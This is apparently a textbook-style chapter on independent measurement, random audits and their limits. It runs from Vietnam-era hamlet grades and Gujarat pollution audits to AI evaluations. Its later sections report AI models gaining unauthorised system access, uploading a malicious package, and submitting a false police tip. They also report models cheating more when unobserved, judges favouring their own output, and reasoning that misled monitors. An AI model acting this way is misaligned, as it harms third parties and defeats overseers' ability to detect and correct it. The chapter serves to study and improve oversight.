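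## Independent measurement and what makes a source independent

An overseer who doubts a report can ask someone else for the same figure. An *independent measurement* is a second figure for the same quantity whose errors do not come from the overseen party. If the overseen party reports R₁ = T + e₁ and another source reports R₂ = T + e₂, each a true value plus an error, then

R₁ − R₂ = e₁ − e₂

Subtracting one source's figure from another's cancels out the true value, so comparing the two shows only how far their errors differ. If both sources are 20 points too high, they agree perfectly.

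Four questions help an overseer judge how independent a source is:

- *Who collects the figure?* The overseen party can tell its own staff what to find.
- *Who pays for it?* A contractor who wants more work has a reason not to embarrass the client.
- *Who chooses the cases?* An honest inspector learns little from units that the overseen party picked.
- *Do the errors have a common cause?* Two honest sources will repeat the same mistake if both heard it from the same official.

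### The field test of the hamlet grades

By June 1967 MACV thought the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) was ready for a test, and it wanted an outside organisation to run the test rather than the staff who ran the system. An Army evaluation unit hired the Simulmatics Corporation, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which began fieldwork that August.

Pool and colleagues describe two groups of researchers in the company's report. American analysts, each paired with a Special Forces officer, questioned the advisers in 40 districts, about 18 per cent of the districts with advisers. In 28 of these 40 districts, students from Saigon interviewed 543 residents and 66 officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups coordinated only in Saigon, so that people in the districts would not connect them.

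The analysts then read the interviews and graded the answers on the HES's own scale. This gave three ratings to compare with the adviser's: one based on the residents' answers, one on the hamlet chief's, and the analysts' own judgement after reading both. The study used the correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

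| Correlation with the advisers' grades | Overall | Security only | Development only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | .07 | not available | not available |
| Hamlet chiefs | .35 | .53 | .30 |
| Analysts | .23 | .53 | .14 |

The residents' ratings had almost no relationship with the advisers'. The two were within one letter grade of each other in 73 of the 106 hamlets (68.9 per cent), but chance alone would have produced about 71 (66.8 per cent). Chance agreement is high because a one-grade margin is so wide. Two raters who assigned B, C and D at random, each equally often, would be within one grade of each other 78 per cent of the time.

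Advisers and residents agreed most about Viet Cong attacks on the hamlet, where the correlation was .38. It was .27 for education, .10 for medical services, .02 for welfare, and zero for how well the government managed the hamlet. A villager should know whether there is a clinic nearby and whether anyone gets help, so residents were arguably the better witnesses on medical services and welfare.

### Whose ratings were wrong

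The low correlations do not prove that the advisers were wrong. Pool and colleagues point out that each rating used for comparison was itself unreliable, which lowers any measure of agreement. If two ratings correlate with the truth at a and b, and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at a × b. The overall correlation of .35 between advisers' and chiefs' ratings would result if each correlated with the truth at .59. The residents' ratings would then correlate with the truth at only .12.

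That is possible, since a villager talking to a strange student from Saigon may have been careful about what to say, and the analysts had to turn the answers into grades. But the calculation assumes that the advisers' and chiefs' errors were independent, which they probably were not. Of the 40 advisers, 30 named the Vietnamese district chief as a source for their grades, and 18 named village and hamlet chiefs. If a chief told both the adviser and the student that the school was open, the agreement between the adviser's grade and the chief's answer shows only that the chief was consistent. The analysts' ratings were no more independent, because the analysts always set them between the residents' and the chief's.

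The choice of hamlets also affected the result. The advisers had graded one of the 106 hamlets A, about 45 B, 42 C and 18 D. None was an E or a Viet Cong hamlet, because the researchers thought it too dangerous to visit any. About 83 per cent of the sample therefore had grades that MACV called relatively secure (A, B or C), compared with fewer than half of all hamlets at the time. This selection probably made the HES look worse in one way, since it is easier to tell a peaceful hamlet from an enemy one than to tell a B from a C. But it also left the least certain grades unchecked, because advisers tended to visit fewer of their hamlets in insecure districts. In the districts that advisers considered least secure, 7 of 11 advisers visited fewer than 60 per cent of their hamlets, compared with 3 of 14 in the most secure districts.

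### "Basically sound"

Pool and colleagues nevertheless called the HES "basically sound as a reporting device" for the country and for areas down to the size of a district. They had several reasons. Every comparison came out at least slightly better than chance. Advisers, chiefs and analysts agreed fairly well about security. In 20 of 28 districts, the adviser's average rating for the whole district was within one grade of the analysts' average. And if advisers were too optimistic by a steady amount, the trend would still be right.

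The argument about security is the most convincing, although the chiefs' influence on the advisers weakens it. The argument about districts depends on counting ratings one grade apart as agreement, and the authors don't report how much agreement of this kind would occur by chance. An error of one grade could also greatly change the national percentage. In January 1969, for example, 60 per cent of rated hamlets had grades A to C, and most of those were Cs. If every grade had been one letter too high, the correct figure would have been about 23 per cent.

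The claim about trends holds if the bias is steady, but a study that visited each hamlet once could not show that it was. Later historical work is less favourable to the HES. According to the abstract of Feichtinger (2022), in *Computing Counterinsurgency*, the HES could not adequately capture the dynamics of the war, and the movement of refugees was one of its difficulties.

The study's summary also states that advisers "are not inflating their ratings". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that advisers were more optimistic than the other sources overall, and substantially so about development, though no more optimistic about security and perhaps slightly less. The adviser's rating was more than one grade above the residents' in 31 hamlets and more than one grade below in only 2.

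The researchers seem to have meant something narrower by inflation, raising grades to look successful, and they found little sign of it. Staff at province headquarters, who wrote the advisers' performance reports, denied using the hamlet grades in them. Only two advisers said a Vietnamese official had pressed them for a particular grade, and both said the attempt had failed. All 40 said they honestly tried to report reality. But these are the overseen party's statements about its own honesty. The researchers' promise of anonymity probably encouraged candor, and one adviser admitted taking his superior's reaction into account.

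The study also looked at how grades changed during an adviser's tour of duty. It found no general upward drift and concluded that the increases in most provinces were too small to suggest that advisers wanted to show progress. Yet in its table of changes by province and month, increases outnumber decreases by about five to one. Some of the improvement was presumably real, since the national figures rose in 1967, and a mid-year revision of the system caused some of the largest changes. The study acknowledges that some declines may have gone unreported.

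Seven advisers had district averages more than a grade above the analysts'. Six of them spoke no Vietnamese. All seven worked without an American civilian adviser in the district, and in the nine districts that had one, the advisers' and analysts' averages always agreed. With only 28 districts, this evidence is suggestive at best. Still, an officer who cannot speak to villagers depends on officials and interpreters, and he can adopt their optimism even if he has no wish to please a superior.

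Simulmatics was only partly independent on the four questions. Its researchers collected the data, but the Army paid them, directed the project and flew them to the districts, and nobody could release the report without MACV's written permission. The war limited which hamlets the researchers could choose, and the chiefs' information had reached the advisers too. The company reported the embarrassing .07, but in a footnote on page 24, while "basically sound" appears in the summary. Pool and colleagues also proposed settling who was right by studying five or six hamlets, and the advisers who graded them, in depth.

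### Counting the dead from the enemy's own papers

American and South Vietnamese troops captured many enemy documents, including account books, ration lists and medical reports. These had an advantage over the body count because a Viet Cong clerk recording how many men needed rice was not trying to make the figures look good to MACV.

*A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the studies that Pentagon analysts based on these papers. The analysts worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, outside MACV's chain of command. They sent about 350 copies of a monthly journal to other officials, including those they criticised, and asked for rebuttals.

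The method works out what share of a typical enemy unit died each month, then applies that share to the whole enemy force:

K = d × S

Here K is the number killed, d is the monthly death rate in the documents, and S is the enemy's strength summed over the months in question.

MACV made the first attempt early in 1967, using 70 documents covering units of 18,792 men. It estimated a death rate of 2.13 per cent a month and about 58,000 enemy killed in 1966, within 5 per cent of the official body count of 55,524. When the Pentagon analysts reviewed the work that November, they found that MACV had wrongly treated every document as covering one month, when many covered longer periods. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 dead over six months, or 1.9 per cent a month, but MACV had counted this as 11.2 per cent a month.

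Correcting the periods lowered the average rate to 1.48 per cent. Using better estimates of enemy strength as well reduced the total for 1966 to roughly 44,000, a fifth below the body count. This figure still applied the loss rate of combat units to the whole enemy force, although combat units made up less than half of it. The analysts also did not know how MACV had picked its 70 documents. An officer who wanted to support the body count could have chosen documents that did so, although there is no evidence that this happened.

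In January 1968 the analysts published their own estimate, from 84 documents, and in October they revised it using 136.

| Enemy killed in action, 1965–67 | |
|---|---|
| Official body count | 179,100 |
| January 1968 study | 127,400 |
| October 1968 study | 84,600 |

The January study estimated that the body count was about 40 per cent above the true figure. The analysts suggested that the excess came from double counting, faulty counts and the deaths of civilians whom the Viet Cong had forced to carry supplies. But they also estimated far more desertions than MACV did, and many losses from disease, so their total for all enemy losses was 386,000, compared with the official 289,000.

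The October study covered the period up to June 1968 and put total losses at 231,900, 53 per cent of the official figure. Much of the change came from how the analysts chose their documents. In January they had calculated the death rate only from documents that reported deaths. In October they also included complete reports that showed no losses. Suppose ten units of 100 men file reports for a month, and five report four dead each while the other five report none. The true death rate is 2 per cent, but an analyst who leaves out the reports without deaths gets 4 per cent.

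The other big change shows how little evidence some of the figures rested on. In January, 7 documents about guerrilla units implied that a large share of guerrillas deserted every month. By October the analysts had 12 such documents, which implied a rate of only about 0.5 per cent. The lower rate removed 98,400 deserters from the estimate.

Even the method of averaging greatly changed the estimate. For combat units in the first half of 1968, three ways of calculating the death rate from the same 17 documents gave 1.53, 5.43 and 8.15 per cent a month. Applying these rates to MACV's figures for enemy strength gives estimates of 12,500, 44,300 and 66,500 dead. The analysts used the middle figure and acknowledged that the choice was arbitrary.

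The October estimate is probably too low. The documents implied that 10,300 men deserted or went missing in 1967, not counting prisoners, but the South Vietnamese amnesty programme registered 17,700 military defectors that year. Officials may have padded that number, but defectors did have to turn up at a centre in person. The post-war Vietnamese figures also suggest a higher total. Combat deaths in those figures are between 60 and 91 per cent of the American count for the whole war, depending on how the missing are treated. The January study's 71 per cent is within that range and the October study's 47 per cent falls below it, although the periods differ.

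One reason may be S, the enemy's strength. The death rate came from the enemy's papers, but the analysts multiplied it by MACV's order of battle, the estimate that MACV had fought to keep low in 1967. If the real force was larger than MACV listed, more of the enemy died than the analysts calculated. An estimate can therefore use independent documents and still contain errors from the overseen party's figures.

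On balance, the captured documents are good evidence that the body count was too high, since all the corrected estimates fall below it, but they don't reliably show by how much.

### Asking the villagers

The HES recorded what an American officer thought of a hamlet. By 1970 the pacification agency was also asking villagers for their views, much as Lansdale had suggested in 1962. Its Pacification Attitude Analysis System (PAAS) surveyed rural people about security, politics and economic development. Interviewers asked, for instance, how well local officials kept the community safe and whether the government was running its land reform fairly. The December 1970 edition of CORDS's *Pacification Attitude Analysis Systems* also had sections on land reform and on the use of artillery and air strikes.

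The Pacification Studies Group, an office of CORDS at MACV headquarters, collected the PAAS data. CORDS ran pacification, so it was asking the public about its own work, and PAAS was no more independent than the HES in its management or funding. But the two sources had different errors. An adviser might overrate a hamlet because he never heard the villagers' complaints, while a villager might not repeat those complaints to an interviewer who could be working for the government. An improvement in both sources was therefore better evidence than an improvement in either alone, unless people had become more afraid to criticise the government as its control grew.

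The surveys seem to have recorded some unwelcome opinions. Dell and Querubín, who used the rounding of hamlet scores to study bombing, also compared places on either side of a boundary between two military regions. American forces on one side relied on overwhelming firepower, while those on the other emphasized winning people over more. People on the firepower side reported worse attitudes toward the United States and the South Vietnamese government. The economists call the effect only plausible, since the regions may have differed in other ways. But the surveys would have shown no difference if frightened villagers had all given the same approving answers.

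### When outsiders rerun a company's test

An AI company's test score is easier to check than a body count, because an outsider with access to the model can run the test again. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored about 2 per cent. When the company released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and found that it solved about 10 per cent.

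OpenAI's report may have been accurate. Its 25 per cent came from a setting that used a great deal of computing power, and its chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's. The released o3 was a different version from the one announced, and Epoch used 290 problems, whereas OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180. But a customer who expected the product to solve a quarter of such problems would have been wrong, and only an outside test of the product could establish that.

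Epoch was not wholly independent of OpenAI either. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only after the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them, and later held back 50 solutions as a check. Epoch published a much lower figure than OpenAI did, which is some evidence that the funding did not determine the result.

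A retest can also reveal that the company tested a different model from the one it released. In April 2025 Meta advertised a second-place score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it described as experimental. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the site added it.

An evaluator that is independent of the developer may still have a stake in the results. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. DeepSeek had no influence over the tests, but the department also promotes American AI, and the Commerce Secretary greeted the results as proof of American dominance. The findings may well be right, but a sceptic would want them to come from an evaluator with nothing to gain from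 either result.

Rerunning a test also repeats its faults. When models had seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified in training, an outsider who ran the same 500 problems would have got the same misleadingly high score as the company. The outsider would have been independent in collecting the figure and paying for the work, but the error came from the problems. Writing new problems avoids this error but costs much more.

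The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds its own tests. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a test in which the institute had two OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. Both succeeded in every completed run without human help. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

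Here an outsider confirmed a company's alarming assessment of its own products, using a test the company had not designed. However, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute's independence did not prevent that mistake, but OpenAI had not made the same one.

### AI models as judges

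Testers often use one AI model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and people chose the same answer from a pair more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 per cent higher than people gave them, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25 per cent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers. The researchers thought they had too little data to be sure that these differences showed bias.

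Later work gives more reason to suspect that models are biased when they judge their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models unlabelled summaries of news articles, some of which the models had written. The models recognised their own summaries more often than chance, and when the researchers trained them to recognise their work better, they also favoured it more. The models date from 2023, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. An overseer can easily test for it by having people grade a sample of the same answers and checking whether the judge gives models of its own family higher scores than people do.

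Using another company's model as the judge removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but not the errors that models share. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has three equally tempting wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. Wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, so some of the matching would also occur among people. More worryingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them.

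Suppose an agent makes 30 mistakes in 100 tasks. A judge that misses one mistake in ten, regardless of type, wrongly approves 3 tasks. A judge that would have made half of those mistakes itself accepts those 15 and perhaps 1 or 2 of the others, so it wrongly approves about 16. A judge's general accuracy may not reveal how many of the agent's mistakes it shares.

### What an auditor may see, and who pays

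An evaluator who can only send questions to a model learns less than one who can also read its reasoning, switch off its safeguards or ask how the company trained it. This additional access requires the company's cooperation. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning before release and answered a list of questions about its training. METR could not verify the answers, and it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report because it drew on confidential information.

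That sort of access is better than testing a finished product from outside, but it also gives the company some control over what the public learns. Simulmatics was in a similar position, since it needed the Army's helicopters to reach the hamlets and MACV's permission to release its report. METR does not accept payment from companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access to their models.

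A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the firms they audit. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared plants that chose and paid their own auditors with plants that were randomly assigned one. The randomly assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements.

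Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the new way of paying auditors from that of the repeated measurements. The old auditors were also outsiders with the same training and equipment, but this had not made their reports accurate.

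### Rules on external evaluation

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for serious risks, in addition to its own tests. The company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, found no qualified evaluator.

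The code improves on voluntary testing because a company that tests without outsiders has to explain why. But the company still appoints the evaluator, much as the plants in Gujarat did. The exception for similar models also relies, at least at first, on the company's own argument that the new model resembles the old one.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress, none of which was law on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

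The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. This would improve access the most, and the evaluators would not depend on the company for their pay. They would still need to choose their own tests, because an evaluator who runs the company's benchmarks and has the company's models grade the results would reproduce most of the errors in the company's report.

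## Random sampling and audits

Government evaluators working inside an AI company would still be too few to check every task its agents report, but checking a small share can be enough if they choose the reports at random. A *random audit* is a full check of cases drawn by chance, which the reporter cannot choose or predict. A few hundred audits can correct a figure based on thousands of biased reports, because the auditor only has to estimate the average error.

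### Correcting a biased report

The auditor adds the average error in the audited cases to the reported figure:

corrected estimate = reported average + average of (truth − report) in the audited cases

Suppose an AI agent reports success on 92 per cent of 10,000 tasks. An auditor checks 200 of them at random and finds 24 failures that the agent reported as successes. The agent's other 176 reports are correct. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, truth minus report is −1 for each of the 24 false reports and 0 for the rest. The average is −24/200, or −12 percentage points, so the corrected success rate is 80 per cent.

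Another draw of 200 tasks would have given a slightly different answer. The usual margin of error, which covers the true rate in about 95 draws out of 100, is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.045

The true rate is therefore probably between 75.5 and 84.5 per cent. The margin depends on how many tasks the auditor checks and hardly at all on how many the agent did, so it would be almost the same if the agent had done a million. Halving the margin would require checking four times as many tasks.

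The agent's reports are still useful. If the auditor ignored them and counted only the real successes among the 200 audited tasks, the margin would be 5.5 points, and reducing it to 4.5 would take about 300 audits. The reports save roughly 100 audits because they are right about most tasks.

All this depends on drawing the tasks at random. If the team that runs the agent picks 2,000 tasks it has already double-checked, the auditor may find no errors and leave the figure at 92 per cent, a less accurate result that takes ten times as much work.

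The auditor also needs to draw each task separately. Picking 20 customers and checking ten tasks for each is quicker, but errors often come in batches, for instance because the agent has trouble with one customer's software. If the correlation between errors for the same customer is 0.3, the 200 audits give only as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, separately drawn ones, and the margin of error grows to 8.7 points.

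### Looking for rare events

A sample that measures a common error well can easily miss a rare one. If a share p of tasks contains a violation, such as deleting a file the agent was told to keep, the chance that n random audits include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Audits | 1 violation in 100 tasks | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
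| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

If there is one violation per 1,000 tasks, the 200 audits that corrected the success rate so well would probably find none. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the auditor needs about 3/p audits, where p is the violation rate, or 3,000 in this case. By the same formula, an auditor who finds no violations in 200 audits can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which could still mean up to 150 violations in 10,000 tasks.

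Sampling few tasks also delays discovery. If the auditor checks 1 per cent of tasks, an average of 100 violations will occur by the time one turns up in the sample. An agent that commits ten violations a day would be caught after about ten days, plus the time the audit takes. If it committed one a month, the average wait would be more than eight years.

Some behaviour that worries developers seems to be rarer still. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that automated monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002 per cent. If the dishonesty rate were two in a million, an auditor would need to check about 1.5 million random responses for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. The true rates may be higher, since these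 figures exclude any cases the monitor missed.

### Checking risky cases more often

An auditor who knows which kinds of cases are riskiest can improve on simple random sampling with *stratified sampling*. The auditor divides the cases into groups, samples randomly within each group, and weights the results by the groups' actual sizes.

Suppose 1,000 of the agent's 10,000 tasks involve customers' personal data and the other 9,000 are routine. A plain draw of 200 would include only about 20 of the sensitive tasks. The auditor instead checks 100 from each group and finds 30 false claims of success among the sensitive tasks and 10 among the routine ones. Simply pooling them gives 40 out of 200, or 20 per cent, which is wrong because the sensitive tasks are heavily over-represented. Weighting by size gives

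0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%

The overall correction is the same as before, and the auditor now knows that the agent misreports sensitive tasks three times as often as other tasks. The margin for the sensitive group falls from about 20 points to 9, while the margin for the overall figure rises from 4.5 to 5.4. This tradeoff seems worthwhile if mistakes with personal data do much more harm than other mistakes.

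*Risk-weighted sampling* takes this further by giving each case its own chance of selection. Suppose software marks 100 of 10,000 tasks as suspicious, and the auditor checks all of those and a random 1 per cent of the rest. Each violation found counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. If the auditor finds eight violations among the suspicious tasks and one among the others, the estimate is 8 + 100 = 108. This is very rough, because the unmarked tasks could contain a handful of violations or more than 500, but without the random 1 per cent the auditor would have reported only 8. Every case needs some chance of selection, because weighting can't correct for a group that nobody checked.

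In 1967 the Simulmatics researchers, Pool and colleagues, had the groups they needed for a stratified sample but did not draw districts at random within them. They chose 40 districts that varied in geography, security and government priority. The military judged 35 per cent of these districts to be high-security, 37.5 per cent medium and 27.5 per cent low. The researchers wanted enough districts of each kind to see what influenced the ratings, and they did not try to match the country's proportions. That was sensible for their purpose, but nobody could use their results to correct the national percentage.

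The number of visits was not the main obstacle. If one in five secure grades had been wrong, a sample of 106 hamlets, each chosen independently at random, would have measured that share to within about 8 percentage points. The researchers drew their 106 from 28 districts, which would have widened the margin somewhat.

### What the Gujarat experiment found

Random checks can also make the original reports more accurate. The experiment by Duflo and colleagues with pollution auditors in Gujarat is good evidence, because the researchers had both the auditors' reports and repeat measurements of the same plants.

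The old system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants paid an average of 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

The researchers studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

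- Auditors, whom the researchers assigned at random, received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73 per cent had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. In the repeat measurements, only 19 per cent were in that range and 59 per cent were over the limit.

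Auditors at these plants reported about 84.5 per cent of readings across all pollutants as within the limits. The average difference between the repeat measurements and the reports was −28.8 points, so the correction formula gives a rate of 55.7 per cent. This rate holds for the plants the engineers visited but may not hold for the whole state, because the researchers favoured plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

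Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. The fall is not explained by better auditors joining the scheme. Fifteen auditing firms worked under both the old and new rules in the second year, and the researchers found a similar effect when they compared reports from the same firm. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat measurements.

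Pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, and in the year before the study it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Plant owners probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

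Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and applying them to AI calls for particular caution. Two teams with the same equipment can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is safe to release. Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of auditors to assign at random, whereas only a few companies build the most capable models. And the experiment changed the behaviour of people with money at stake, so it does not show how a model would respond to audits. The results are most likely to apply to outside evaluators whom AI companies choose themselves.

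### Cases outside the sample

Random sampling corrects only the part of the record that auditors can reach. The Simulmatics interviewers visited no hamlets graded E or VC. According to figures collected by Moïse, those grades covered 4,783 of the 11,830 rated hamlets in South Vietnam (40 per cent) in January 1967 and 4,276 of 11,846 (36 per cent) a year later.

Gaps of this size can add far more uncertainty than the margin of error accounts for. Suppose auditors can check only 60 per cent of an agent's tasks and find that 80 per cent of those succeeded. If all the other tasks failed, the overall success rate is 48 per cent. If they all succeeded, it is 88 per cent. More audits of the reachable tasks would barely narrow this 40-point range.

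The missing E and VC hamlets, though, had less effect on the headline percentage in Vietnam than one might expect from their number. They already counted against the government, so visiting them could only have raised its share. An auditor who suspects inflated grades should mainly visit hamlets graded A, B or C, just as an auditor of an AI agent should mainly check the successes it claims.

Two smaller gaps were more harmful. First, a sample drawn from the government's lists could not include the Viet Cong hamlets missing from them. Second, the interviewers covered between one and seven hamlets in most districts, and the number depended partly on security. If an adviser grades a hamlet B and the auditors find it too dangerous to enter, the grade is probably wrong. Replacing that hamlet with a safer one removes the kind of error the audit should find. The auditors should count the grade as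 an error, or at least report how many such hamlets they skipped.

AI companies can have similar gaps in their logs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's safety filters from blocking dangerous requests and from logging what they flagged. About 50,000 contractors with this access produced around 133 million exchanges. Flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer, so an auditor sampling the review log at random would have found none of them, however large the sample.

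Unlike MACV, Anthropic could go back to its raw records, because it had kept the transcripts. It used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to read what the contractors had written. An auditor can look for exchanges missing from a log by comparing the number of exchanges in it with a count kept for another purpose, such as billing.

### Auditors who misjudge the work

The correction formula assumes that the auditor judges each checked task correctly. If the auditors in the worked example overlook a quarter of the failures, there were really 32 false claims, not the 24 they found, and the corrected success rate should be 76 per cent instead of 80. Checking 2,000 tasks would make the result more misleading, because the margin of error would shrink to about 1.4 points around the wrong figure. The money would be better spent having specialists recheck a random sample of the work that passed, as the college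 engineers did in Gujarat.

Auditors can err even when a machine has already flagged the problem. In April 2026 Anthropic froze its training environments, the automatically scored tasks it trains its models on, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults such as broken tasks or openings for reward hacking. The company also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

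The overseen party can also persuade an auditor to accept its account. In an assessment published on 9 September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In the most worrying one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

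Anthropic later tested whether its new monitors, AI models that read such reasoning after the fact, would have caught the incidents. They missed this one because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The company's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour in its tests. Auditors should probably look at an agent's actions before reading its explanation.

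### Models that recognise a test

In Gujarat, plants arranged the dates of their auditors' visits in advance, so an owner could switch on the cleaning equipment for the day. An AI model may also find signs of a test in its instructions, such as an artificial task or an invented company. Recent evaluation reports describe models that behave differently when they recognise a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. An auditor who ran 200 tests on Fable 5.2 with a prompt that mentioned a benchmark would find cheating in about 7 per cent, give or take 3.5 points. Without that mention the rate was 34 per cent, so the small margin of error would give the auditor false confidence.

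A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In the four cybersecurity incidents, the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. When Anthropic recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. Developers therefore can't correct test results by assuming that tests always understate bad behaviour by the same amount.

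Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in actual use is an open research problem.

Sampling real use avoids much of this difficulty. The auditor picks from tasks the model has already finished, so nothing in a task could have shown the model that it would be checked. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an audit would have to behave well on every task that might later be picked.

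However, auditors have a harder time establishing the truth in real use than in tests, which come with an answer key. The customer may be the only person who knows whether the agent's work was good. Privacy rules may also keep auditors from seeing some customers' data, which leaves another gap in the sample. A new model has no real use to sample before its release, and an audit of real use finds a harmful action only after the harm has happened.

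### Coverage and delay in 2026

Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally had software review only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. On 31 August the company reported that it had extended this after-the-fact monitoring to most of its staff's use of agents built on its most advanced models. Staff use these agents for ordinary work, so the monitoring covers real use as well as tests.

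Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows how hard it can be to review so many transcripts after the fact. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. The search, which relied on an AI agent, had missed a batch of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while gathering material for an independent investigation that METR was preparing. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

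Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million of them (1.9 per cent), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

Random sampling would have been very unlikely to find these incidents. The four incidents took place in seven runs, and if each run is one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had a 1.4 per cent chance of including any of them. A targeted search was the only practical option, but it is hard to know how much such a search misses. A search that catches only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four about 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic also designed its search after seeing all four incidents, so finding them again was a fairly easy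 test.

A random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan passed over would help only a little. If an auditor read 3,000 of them and found nothing, more than 400,000 of the rest could still contain incidents.

A less serious case took more than two months to come to light. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the submission, in which the model claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

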